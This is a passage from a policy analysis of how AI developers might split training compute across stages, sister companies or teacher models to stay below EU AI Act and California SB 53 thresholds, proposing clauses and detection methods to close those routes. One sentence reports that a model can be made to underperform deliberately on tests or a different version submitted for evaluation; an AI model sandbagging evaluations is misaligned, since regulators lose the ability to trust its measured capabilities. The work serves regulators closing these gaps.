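The nearest precedent in technology is the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which places duties on very large online platforms, known as gatekeepers. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain size thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company with 60 million users could try to split its service into two with 30 million each.

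Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits a company from using contractual, commercial, technical or other means to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services in order to circumvent the Act's thresholds (text from Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*). If the European Commission suspects a company of doing this, it can demand any information it considers necessary to find out.

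The EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits companies from splitting a service only if they do it to avoid the thresholds. More importantly, splitting does not prevent the Commission from designating the company as a gatekeeper. A company that divides its service therefore risks an investigation and may still have to meet a gatekeeper's duties. The EU's AI Act has a comparable power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP, but no matching ban on splitting.

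The table sets the rules side by side.

| Rule | What people split | Purpose or effect | Period | Does a genuine reason help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank reporting, aggregation | Cash payments | Effect, if the bank knows | One business day | No |
| US bank reporting, structuring offence | Cash payments | Purpose | None | Only if the person was not trying to evade the report |
| EU mergers, Article 5(2) | Sale of a business | Effect | Two years | No |
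| US mergers, asset purchases | Sale of assets | Effect | 180 days | No |
| US mergers, anti-avoidance rule | Any deal | Purpose, then substance | None | Only if its benefit doesn't come from avoiding or delaying the filing |
| EU procurement, Article 5 | Public contracts | Purpose for the estimate, effect for the division | Twelve months for recurring contracts | Yes, for dividing a contract, if objective |
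| EU environmental assessment | Projects | Effect | None | No |
| EU corporate tax, Article 6 | Steps in an arrangement | Purpose, if the arrangement is not genuine | None | Yes, if commercially valid |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | Platform services | Purpose | None | Yes, but the Commission can still designate the company |

### Where the comparison with training compute is weak

Cash and contract prices are exact, and a bank or seller usually has its own record of them, whereas a training compute figure is only the developer's own estimate. Eight cheques for $9,500 are strong evidence that someone had the $10,000 limit in mind. A reported total of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP is much weaker evidence, because the true figure could be on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

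Ordinary reasons for splitting are also much more common in AI training than in banking. Few people have a good reason to visit several banks to pay one debt, but nearly every developer trains in stages. Each stage usually produces a working model, so a court applying the interdependence test from tax law would often find that the first stage made sense without the second. Inferring an intent to stay under the threshold from the pattern alone, as the IRS did with deposits, would be even less reliable for training runs.

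Aggregation works best when the pieces add up to what the law is meant to regulate. Someone who buys a company in two halves ends up with the whole company, and digging up four strips of bog leaves a larger hole than digging up one. Compute adds up to a more capable model only if it goes into the same weights or reaches them indirectly, for example through a teacher model. It would therefore make little sense to add up the compute of unrelated developers, even though environmental law adds up the effects of unrelated projects.

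Look-back periods don't work well for a single model. An agency can count back two years from the date of a merger, but a model's weights still reflect training done three years ago. The EU and California already count that earlier training without a time limit, so a two-year period would weaken their rules for a single developer. A two-year period would be more useful for a series of modifications by another company.

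Late review also has different consequences for mergers and AI models. Merger agencies want to review a deal before it closes because separating two companies afterwards is very hard. If a regulator discovers that a finished model is over the threshold, the developer can still evaluate it before release, unless it has already published the weights.

A fixed cash threshold also covers more payments over time, while a fixed compute threshold covers less because training becomes more efficient. The $10,000 cash threshold was already in force when Ratzlaf bought his cheques, and inflation has since brought many more ordinary payments above it. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the US Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds for banks.

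## Which accounting rules and clauses would close these routes?

Splitting training between affiliates, or into a series of small modifications, is fairly easy to stop, because the law only has to combine compute totals that the companies already track. Distillation is harder to address because the teacher model's training compute isn't spent on training the student's parameters, so the law has to extend the teacher's legal status to the student instead. A clause based on the developer's purpose can address some of the remaining routes, though slowly. None of these rules covers a model that is powerful because its developer trained it efficiently, so a regulator also needs a power that doesn't depend on compute.

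### A case to test the rules on

Companies A and B have the same owner. A pre-trains a model and releases it. B, whose contract describes it as an independent customer, trains the model further in two stages and releases the result under its own name. The figures are invented and include only compute that directly updates the parameters.

| Stage | Company | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Share of the original | Share of the previous version |
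|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, then first release | A | 7.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 | | |
| Continued pre-training | B | 1.3 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^24 | 17% | 17% |
| Reinforcement learning, then second release | B | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 | 19% | 16% |

The second release took 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just over the EU threshold, but it's possible that nobody has to notify the Commission. A's own release is below the threshold. If the Commission accepts that B is independent and counts each stage separately, each of B's stages uses well under a third of the original compute, so B doesn't become a provider.

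B also prepared the model for reinforcement learning by training it on a billion tokens of worked solutions from a teacher model, which A trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and has never released. Generating these solutions took negligible compute.

California's SB 53 leaves a similar gap if the figures are ten times larger. Excluding the teacher's operations, A would have used 7.5 × 10^25 operations and B 2.7 × 10^25, so neither would be a frontier developer on the narrow reading of the law.

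### Carrying the base model's compute forward

Under a rule of inherited compute, a model's total includes the compute behind whatever weights its training started from.

> *Illustrative clause:* A model's training compute includes the compute used to train any parameters that its training started from or that its developer merged into it, no matter who trained them or when. Compute that merged models have in common counts once.

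The European Commission's guidelines already count this way, so in the EU the clause would mainly make the rule binding. In California it would settle what happens when a developer starts from a narrow model that isn't a "foundation model". It would also cover model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute and would adjust the count to allow for the saving. That adjustment seems unnecessary once the total includes the smaller model's compute, since the remaining saving is an ordinary gain in efficiency.

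In the test case, the clause confirms the total of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP but makes nobody responsible for it. The clause should only establish the model's total, and a separate rule should decide who has duties. Otherwise, a start-up that lightly adapted a large open model would take on a frontier developer's duties.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the base model. The AI Act requires providers to document that figure for the AI Office, but it exempts many open models below the systemic-risk threshold, which are the easiest for other companies to build on. Legislators could keep the exemption but require these providers to publish their training compute with the weights. A figure rounded to one digit, such as 8 × 10^24 FLOP, would be precise enough for a modifier but of little use to a competitor. A modifier that relied on the figure in good faith should face no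 penalty if the figure was wrong.

### Adding up one modifier's changes

The EU's one-third rule needs two repairs, a sum that includes earlier steps and a denominator that doesn't grow with them.

> *Illustrative clause:* To apply the one-third criterion, a modifier adds up the compute of all the training it has done on a model's parameters in the 24 months before a release. It compares the total with the training compute of the original model, which is the latest version provided by another company.

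B's two stages total 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 36 per cent of A's 7.5 × 10^24. B therefore becomes a provider, and it must notify the Commission because its model's total compute is above 10^25 FLOP. Neither repair would have been enough alone. The same sum is only 31 per cent of the 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the version B had just modified.

The definition of the original model also covers longer chains of modification. Because B is now a provider, its release is the original for any company that modifies it next. If B had stayed below a third, the next company would still measure its modification against A's model.

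Added compute is totalled for each set of parameters, not for each company. Suppose a consultancy adapts one open model separately for twenty clients, using 2 per cent of the original training compute each time. It has used 40 per cent in all, but each client's model has received only 2 per cent, so the consultancy should not become a provider. If it later merged the twenty versions into one model, all 40 per cent would count.

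B could avoid the clause by waiting more than two years between stages, but few developers would want to, because the base model would be badly out of date by then. The main benefit of the two-year limit is that small firms don't have to keep training records forever. Legislators could also let modifiers ignore very small steps, but the minimum has to apply to the sum of the steps, because a minimum for each step would let developers avoid the rule by splitting training into smaller steps.

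In California, a frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), each large developer's own safety framework has to describe how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. A company could compare each version only with the one just before it and never find a substantial change. The legislature could prevent this by requiring a comparison with the last version that had a report.

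### Companies that train together

The test case depends on treating A and B as strangers. An attribution rule would count their work on the same model together.

> *Illustrative clause:* The compute a person has used to train a model includes compute used on that model, or on any model it started from, by the person's affiliates and by anyone who trained it with the person under a common plan. Companies are affiliates if they were under common control at any time between the start of training and the release.

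In the EU, B's work would then count as later development by the original provider, so the one-third rule would no longer apply. If the total exceeded 10^25 operations, the group would have to notify the Commission, however little B had added. In California, A and B would each have used 1.02 × 10^26 operations in the tenfold example. Both would therefore be frontier developers, and one report could cover them both.

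The clause adds up training compute only across one model and its ancestors, so it would not combine a conglomerate's ten unrelated small models. Legislators would have to specify that each owner of an equally owned joint venture counts as an affiliate, as American merger law does in effect.

"Common plan" is the vaguest part. It should cover two companies that agree, before the first has finished training a model, that the second will continue the training. It shouldn't cover a company that merely downloads a finished open model under its standard licence, and a safe harbour could exempt that case explicitly. Otherwise, anyone who published weights might be held responsible for training that strangers did with them. Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 would probably qualify for the exemption if Moonshot had finished the model before Cursor chose it, although the two companies also had a commercial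 agreement.

Partners may refuse to show each other their training records, which can reveal a lot about their methods. Each could instead give its compute total to the regulator, which would add the figures and tell both whether they had crossed the threshold. The Commission already has to keep such information confidential. Erben and colleagues recommend a notification in these cases as soon as it is reasonably certain that the original training and the later work will together exceed the threshold. To meet that deadline, partners would still have to share at least their plans with each other.

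### From teacher to student

Counting inherited compute doesn't help with A's unreleased teacher, because B's model never contained the teacher's weights. Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to cover any student of a covered teacher would work here, but it would also burden small teams that distill somebody else's model. A narrower version would apply only when a company distills its own teacher.

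> *Illustrative clause:* A model is covered if its developer trained it on the outputs of another model that is above the compute threshold and that the developer or an affiliate trained, whether or not that other model was released. This clause does not apply if the developer shows that the newly trained model is far less capable than the most advanced models.

This clause would cover B's second release even if that release's own total were 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It would not cover A's first release, because the teacher was not used to produce it.

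Limiting the clause to a company's own teacher models keeps it workable. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a data set made with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. A developer who trains on such data can't realistically trace its origins, but knows which of its own models it has used.

The clause sets no minimum share of training data, because a billion well-chosen tokens may matter more than a trillion ordinary ones. Instead, the exception for weak student models excludes minor cases. A company with a small phone model would have to show that the model was weak, which would take little extra work because developers run benchmarks on their models anyway. The company could even do this before training if forecast benchmark results were accepted, as the Commission accepts them when providers contest a systemic-risk classification.

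A student model whose teacher is below the threshold would still not be covered, because it would have no covered model to inherit that status from. Legislators could count a teacher's training compute toward its student's total when the teacher has only one student, but a company would then train a second student to avoid the rule.

A clause that counts one model's influence on another also needs a limit. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a covered model that discovers a much more efficient architecture, which its developer then uses for a new model below the threshold. They ask whether the new model should be covered too, and whether a third should be if the new model discovers another architecture. A clause that counted ideas from a covered model as well as training data would soon cover every model a leading company made, and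 it would then be simpler to regulate the company.

### A clause for what is left

> *Illustrative clause:* If separate steps in training a model together exceed a compute threshold, and one of the main purposes of separating them was to stay below it, the regulator treats them as a single step. The developer may show that a technical or commercial reason accounts for the separation.

This clause adds nothing in the test case because the other rules already cover it. It would matter if A and B had no common owner or written agreement, only an understanding between their chief executives. It would also matter if B had waited thirty months before the final stage, or if A had built a teacher just below the threshold to train a single student. In each case the regulator would need evidence of the reason for the arrangement, most likely from internal messages.

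The main drawback is that a loosely worded clause could leave developers unsure whether it covers ordinary engineering. The wording above limits this uncertainty in two ways. The regulator has to show that the combined total exceeds the threshold before it considers purpose, so a developer whose total is lower has no reason to worry. A developer that pauses to test a model, or changes partners over a price, can also use records it made at the time to show its reasons.

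Binding advance answers would help more. A developer could describe its plan and receive a reply within, say, thirty days. The AI Office already encourages providers to cooperate informally with it during training, and a binding reply would give them something definite in return. If a developer disclosed its plan and the regulator later changed its view, the duties should apply from then on, and the developer should not be fined for the earlier period.

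As in merger law, the clause shouldn't affect a developer that simply does less, in this case by stopping its training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Floors and exceptions for small modifiers

Even with the one-third rule, adding up compute this way could worry a small company that works on open models. Legislators could reassure it with a fixed minimum, for instance by exempting any independent modifier that has added less than 10^24 FLOP in total, which cost about $700,000 at 2024 prices.

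The minimum would let some models cross the threshold unreported. For example, an independent company could add 9 × 10^23 FLOP to a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10^25, without telling anyone. It would have no duties under the present guidelines either, because the added compute is far below a third of the original. The minimum matters more for small base models, since a third of their training compute can be a trivial amount. It should not apply to affiliates or to partners with a common plan, who could otherwise pass a model around and each use the exemption once.

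A rebuttable presumption suits the opposite problem, a model that exceeds the threshold but isn't dangerous. The EU already lets a provider argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the systemic-risk duties end if the Commission agrees. But the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, so it can't get an exemption for an early version and then keep training the model under it.

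The provider can't get the exemption by citing its safety measures. In the Commission's view, a model with strong safeguards still poses a systemic risk, which the safeguards help manage.

### Designating a model by what it can do

No method of adding up training compute can account for everything that makes a model capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that reliance on ever larger pre-training runs made the field unusually easy to regulate, because governments could track the chips and energy and roughly predict the results. Developers can now get better answers by letting a finished model use more compute on each question, and none of the clauses above would count that compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per question can replace a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute.

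The EU's main backstop is the Commission's power under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act to designate models as posing systemic risk. The Commission can use it on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII requires it to consider criteria including training compute, the size of the model and its training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

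Designation doesn't depend on who trained the model, in how many stages or with what teacher. It would be most useful against a company that had used these routes to build a model near the frontier. It would be less useful in the test case, a model trained with 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission says "most advanced" doesn't mean a fixed level of capability, and this model would probably fall well short of the standard when the leading models use ten or a hundred times as much compute. The Commission could then designate it only because of its reach. That may be reasonable, because a model that far behind is also less likely to be dangerous.

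A developer that uses a lawful gap in the compute count benefits from a later start to its duties. If the Commission designates its model for capability or impact, the duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. Had the developer been required to notify the Commission and failed to do so, they would date from the moment the model met the condition for notification. Closing the gaps in the count therefore matters even where the Commission can designate a model. After six months, a designated provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

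A capability test could also be part of the definition. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a 10^26 model of 2024 on common benchmarks. This test would have adjusted automatically as training became more efficient. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling compute every nine months would. At that rate, three years later a developer could match a 10^26 model with about 6 × 10^24 operations. But the test would have required developers to predict benchmark results before training, and later versions of the bill dropped it.

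Developers can also avoid rules based on capability tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous ability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it, and the public currently relies on them to look. Erben and colleagues add that a developer can make a model deliberately underperform, or submit a version for testing that differs from the one it sells. Scores also change with the wording of the questions. Using varied benchmarks and having outsiders run them would help with most of these problems, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so compute is still the better early warning. Capability tests are better for correcting that first assessment once the model can be tested.

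### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main trigger for regulation. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say the amount is only an example and that a law could count spending on compute alone. They estimate that five to ten American companies were at the frontier in 2025.

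Most of the routes stop being useful to a company above the line. The company would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or using. No duty would depend on where one model ends and another begins, so it wouldn't matter whether the company had released one model or ten, or whether a student model had learned from an unreleased teacher. Such a law could also cover risks that don't come from any particular model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm.

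Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the objection that a company could divide its research spending among several subsidiaries. They reply that courts and agencies have long had ways to treat related companies as one, for example in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. They add that an attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. This is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for a partnership between two independent companies that spend $700 million each.

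They find the other objection more worrying, that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they have no full answer to it. Their own evidence strengthens it. They criticise compute thresholds by pointing out that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. But when a capability gets cheaper that quickly, companies that spend far less than $1 billion may soon have it too. In the test case, training the second release would have cost about $7 million at 2024 prices, so the group that made it might also be far below the spending threshold.

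The sample wording also leaves loopholes. It counts spending by calendar year, so a company could spend $900 million between July and December and another $900 million between January and June, then spend nothing for six months, and never be covered. Measuring spending over any twelve consecutive months would be better. The definition of covered research depends partly on whether the developer intends its model to reason roughly as well as a typical person, or can foresee that it will, so a company could try to exclude some of its work by describing it as an ordinary coding product. It could also buy a finished model from a cheaper developer instead of paying for the research.

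Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a mixed trigger, which would apply duties across the whole company once it has trained a single model above 10^26 operations, or once it passes either a compute or a spending line. A leading company could not escape the duties by keeping its next model small, and a smaller company with one very large model would still be covered. They consider this a sensible intermediate step, but it may be better than that, since spending alone misses capable models that are cheap to train and compute alone misses efficient models built by rich companies. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* also describes compute as an attractive measure but cautions against relying on it alone.

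### Who could make these changes?

In the EU, the Commission could make several of these changes by itself through its guidelines, though these would remain non-binding. It can amend or withdraw them whenever practical experience, new technology or a court ruling makes that necessary. It could add the rolling sum and the fixed denominator to the section on modifiers, state that sister companies normally act on each other's behalf, and count the compute used to train an in-house teacher model. The guidelines expressly allow changes to the list of compute that developers may leave out.

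Delegated acts are binding but narrower. Under the Act, the Commission can use them to change the 10^25 threshold, add benchmarks and indicators, and update the criteria in Annex XIII, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If a delegated act made a benchmark score trigger the duty to notify the Commission, as only compute does now, providers of efficient models would have to report those models themselves.

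Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because they expected 10^25 to include too many older models. They also recommended keeping it aimed at the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it twice a year. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt the test case, and the incentive to split training would move to models that use ten times as much compute.

Delegated acts can't redefine who counts as a provider or add a purpose clause. To bind the courts, those changes would need a new regulation from the Parliament and the Council.

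Any change to the definitions needs a starting date. Erben and colleagues note that a developer may plan a model around one definition and find that another applies by the time the model is ready. The fairest rule is probably to apply new definitions only to versions released after a notice period, but to count all the training that went into them. Exempting any run that had already begun would reward developers for starting early and continuing for years.

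In California, the changes have to go through the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but the legislature replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the thresholds from 2027.

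Orrick presents the yearly review as a safeguard against the law spreading to too many developers. The wording works in both directions, though, because it asks the department to keep the definitions aimed at the frontier. The simplest repair fits within the definition of a frontier developer, one of the three the department reviews:

> For example, an amendment could add the italicized words: "… with respect to which the person, *together with its affiliates,* has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power …"

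The law's revenue test already uses those four words. Adding them here would resolve the test case in California without affecting start-ups that fine-tune another company's model, but it would not cover unrelated partners with a common plan.

The California Department of Technology's criteria include simplicity, early certainty and outside verification. Attributing compute to affiliates does well on these criteria because ownership is usually on record. A rule about teacher models does badly on verification because only the developer knows what it trained the student model on. A purpose clause does worst, and it doesn't belong in any of the three definitions, so a legislator would have to propose it separately. The State of California lists the department's report as annual with no end date, so a later report could include what this one omits.

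Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could settle these details differently, so that one state covers a model and another doesn't. New York and California currently share the same definitions and should change them together. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two limits on federal agencies. Courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, now that Chevron deference has ended, and the major questions doctrine requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of great importance. An agency that added up affiliates' compute without express authority might therefore lose in court. If Congress sets a threshold, it should write the rules for adding up compute into the statute.

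### Routes against rules

Designation can cover any route in the table if the finished model is near the frontier or very widely used. A company-based trigger can also cover any of them if the developer spends enough.

| Route | Inherited compute | Rolling sum with a fixed denominator | Attribution across companies | Inherited coverage from a teacher | Purpose clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages within one company | Closes it | Not needed | Not needed | No effect | Not needed |
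| Sister companies in turn | Sets the total, but not who is responsible | Only if the later company adds over a third | Closes it | No effect | Not needed |
| Independent partners with a common plan | Sets the total, but not who is responsible | Only if the later partner adds over a third | Closes it, if the regulator can show the plan | No effect | Helps if the plan is hard to prove |
| One modifier's series of small changes | Sets the total, but not who is responsible | Closes it within 24 months | No effect | No effect | Can cover longer gaps |
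| Small changes by unrelated modifiers | Sets the total, but not who is responsible | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Own teacher above the threshold | No effect | No effect | No effect | Closes it, unless the student is weak | Not needed |
| Own teacher below the threshold | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Only with proof of purpose |
| Another company's teacher | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Rarely |
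| More efficient training, or more compute per answer | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

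## How could a regulator detect split training?

A regulator could detect split training mostly from records that companies already keep, such as training plans, saved checkpoints, contracts and cloud bills. The European Commission can demand these from a model's provider and fine it for a misleading answer. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to report their compute, so the state would probably depend on an insider or a lawsuit. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 makes cloud companies tell a regulator which customers are training large models, although their records are the best outside check on a developer's figures.

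### What connects one stage to the next

In the earlier example, sister companies A and B train one model in turn, although B's contract describes B as an independent customer. To treat the stages as one, the Commission would have to know whether B started from A's weights, how much compute each stage used and whether B was really working for A.

A regulator can answer the first two questions from training records, because a run's logs normally include the checkpoint it started from. Experts can also compare the two models' weights, which are usually much closer if one model was trained from the other than if it was trained from scratch.

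Contracts and payments show whether B worked for A, as do plans made early enough. According to Erben and colleagues, developers typically plan the infrastructure for a large model 3 to 12 months before training, design the model 1 to 3 months before and commit the chips in the last two weeks before it starts. If A's budget from that period already included B's two stages, B would struggle to argue that it had simply built on a finished model. If B's plans date from after A's release, they support B's account.

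| Evidence | What it could show about A and B | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance compute estimate | Whether A planned B's stages from the start | Expected before the large training run | Not required |
| Training records | Which weights B started from, and the compute used | Required, but many open models are exempt | Not required |
| Contracts | Whether B worked for A | The Commission can request them from a provider | SB 53 gives no power to request them |
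| Cloud bills and customer identity | Who paid for the chips, and who owns that company | The Commission can request a provider's own bills | SB 53 gives no power to request them |
| Whistleblowers | Why the companies split the work | Protected since August 2026, within limits | Protected, but SB 53 covers few employees |

*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act requires providers to document the computation used to train a model, the training time and methods, the origin of the data and the known or estimated energy use. The record of data origin should help a regulator detect distillation, since a teacher model's outputs are part of the student's training data.

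Under its guidelines for notifications, the European Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the provider estimated it. It doesn't ask for a list of training stages. Erben and colleagues recommended more detail, including the chips allocated to each training phase, the shortest and longest expected durations and a timetable with milestones. This would help the Commission detect splitting, because it could compare the timetable with what the company and its partners later released.

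*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a developer's transparency report to give a model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts, but not its training compute. Adding compute would do little about splitting, because a company that considers itself below the threshold publishes no report. A better rule would require a short private filing from anyone who trains a model with more than, say, half the threshold. In the tenfold version of the example, A, which used 7.5 × 10^25 operations, would have to file, and the state could then ask what happened to the model afterwards.

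### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues distinguish between developers that report too little compute and developers that don't report a model at all. To detect underreported compute, they suggest checking the two usual estimates, one based on the model's size and data and the other on chip-hours, against each other and against a third based on energy use.

Suppose a developer declares a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Its records also show 10,000 chips running for 60 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and an average utilisation of 40 per cent. That comes to about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the declared figure. The extra compute may have gone to experiments or abandoned runs, which the developer can probably leave out, or to a later training stage that it should have counted.

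Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch as evidence of non-compliance only if it were larger than about tenfold, because two honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. That standard is sensible for accusing someone of fraud, but a regulator looking for a missing stage should start asking questions at a much smaller mismatch. A gap like the one in the example is enough reason to request a list of everything that ran on those chips.

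This check needs no new powers in the EU, but all the figures come from the developer. Cloud companies could provide independent figures, since they already track how many chips each customer rents and for how long in order to bill them. That is enough to calculate an upper limit on the customer's training compute. If everything that A and B rented could not have produced 10^25 FLOP, the regulator does not need to investigate further.

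The main obstacle is legal. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or get help from other governments, above all the United States. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud company for records as proof of compliance. Even a voluntary scheme seems worth having, because it gives an honest developer an easy way to settle doubts. It is worth less when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

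### Looking for training that nobody declared

To find undeclared training, a regulator first needs to know who has enough chips. Erben and colleagues describe identity checks like those banks use against money laundering. Cloud companies would record who their largest customers are, who ultimately owns them and what they want the computing for. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, included a basic version that required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models.

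A regulator could also keep a map of large computing clusters. The same order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the EU's threshold in about 28 hours and California's in under 12 days, so a map of clusters that size would cover the sites of most frontier training. The regulator could draw much of the map from public announcements and reports of large chip sales. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images and energy tracking, but they would use these intrusive methods only as a last resort, for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

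Research on geographically distributed training, such as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, suggests that monitoring individual data centres is not enough and recommends adding whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

A regulator could also use a model's benchmark scores to estimate how much compute it probably needed. Erben and colleagues propose this for spot checks on models declared to be well below the threshold. The method looked more promising in 2025 than it does now, because Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outsiders can easily overestimate the compute behind a capable model. A high score is still a reason to ask a developer for its records, but it's poor evidence of how much compute the developer used.

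### Adding up a customer's workloads

Seferis and Fist propose a system specifically for detecting compute structuring. Cloud companies would identify each customer's large workloads that could be AI training, add up their compute over time and flag the customer for inspection if the total exceeded the legal threshold.

For example, a customer might run three jobs of 4 × 10^25 operations each in a year. None reaches 10^26, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^26, so the system would flag the customer. An inspector would then need to find out whether the jobs had trained one model or three, because the system adds up compute by customer while the law counts it by model.

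The proposal depends on several assumptions about the cloud industry:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- They can measure each workload without looking at the customer's code or data. Seferis and Fist say that they already collect most of what this requires.
- They check who their customers are.
- They report large workloads to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers in place of names if necessary.

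The last assumption is the furthest from being met. Seferis and Fist say this reporting exists only in part. They consider the remaining difficulty mainly political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They think cloud companies might start sharing information voluntarily before such an agreement.

Their paper argues, with supporting algorithms, that detection is "likely feasible". They reason through the kinds of splitting they have identified but don't report running the system on any real or simulated workloads. They also note that public data on cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. Nobody therefore knows how many ordinary customers the system would flag.

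Seferis and Fist accept some false alarms because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which they say cost around $100 million at the time. This is reasonable for a threshold of 10^26. The EU's threshold is far cheaper to reach, so the system could flag many more companies, and inspecting them all would take a much larger staff.

Because the system works customer by customer, it would count A and B as two customers unless it had a record of their common owner. Seferis and Fist assume identity checks that cover names, billing addresses and payment details, which identify the account holder but not the company behind it. Erben and colleagues describe checks that would also cover beneficial owners and corporate structure. With that information, a regulator could group related customers using the kind of control test already used in merger law. Partners with no common owner would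 still appear separately, so the regulator would need their contracts or an insider to link them.

### People who know why

An engineer who prepared the handover from A to B may know things that don't appear in billing records, including whether the companies meant to stay under the threshold. Whistleblowers are probably the most valuable source in a case like this, because B's claim to independence depends heavily on intentions and instructions.

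The EU has made reporting fairly easy. People with a professional connection to a provider can write to the AI Office anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to the legal publication eucrim.

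AIWI, which publishes guidance for AI whistleblowers, says that employees, contractors and suppliers can all use the tool, so staff at a cloud company can too. But the protection from retaliation applies only to people whose contracts are governed by EU law. An engineer with an American contract can still report, but would have to rely mainly on the AI Office to keep the report confidential.

The new whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover few of the people who would know about a developer's compute use. The law defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a member of a safety team, but probably not the engineer who scheduled the training or the accountant who paid for the chips. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that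 late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The law does preserve other employees' rights under California's general whistleblower statute, including the right to report violations of SB 53.

A second gap matters more for split training. SB 53's ban on retaliation applies only to frontier developers. On the narrow reading of that term, the ban would cover neither A nor B in the tenfold example. Their safety staff would then lose the special protection when the state most needed to hear from them. Extending the ban to any company that trains foundation models would solve this without placing any other duty on small developers.

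### Powers and penalties in the EU

The European Commission's main tool is its power to require information. Under *Article 91*, it can make a provider hand over the compulsory documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance. This should be broad enough to cover contracts, cloud bills and the compute used in each stage.

The power applies to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the article doesn't mention cloud companies or business partners. B could therefore object that it can't be questioned because it added too little compute to become a provider. The Commission would reply that B is the provider if the stages count together, and that it can't find out whether they do without asking. That reply is sensible, but the wording leaves room for dispute. The Commission could avoid much of the dispute by first questioning A, which released its own model and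 should have a copy of the contract.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, access may include the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can see. Evaluators with access to the weights could make the comparison between A's model and B's.

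A provider can be fined up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the same maximum as for breaking the Act's other rules, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. It can be fined even if it was only negligent, so the Commission does not have to prove that it left something out deliberately. A misleading answer is therefore risky even for a company with a good legal argument about how to count its training stages.

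The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing or repeated, the five years start only when the conduct ends, which helps the Commission when a case involves steps taken over several years. A request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time spent in court.

### Powers and penalties in California

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation and apply only to *large* frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

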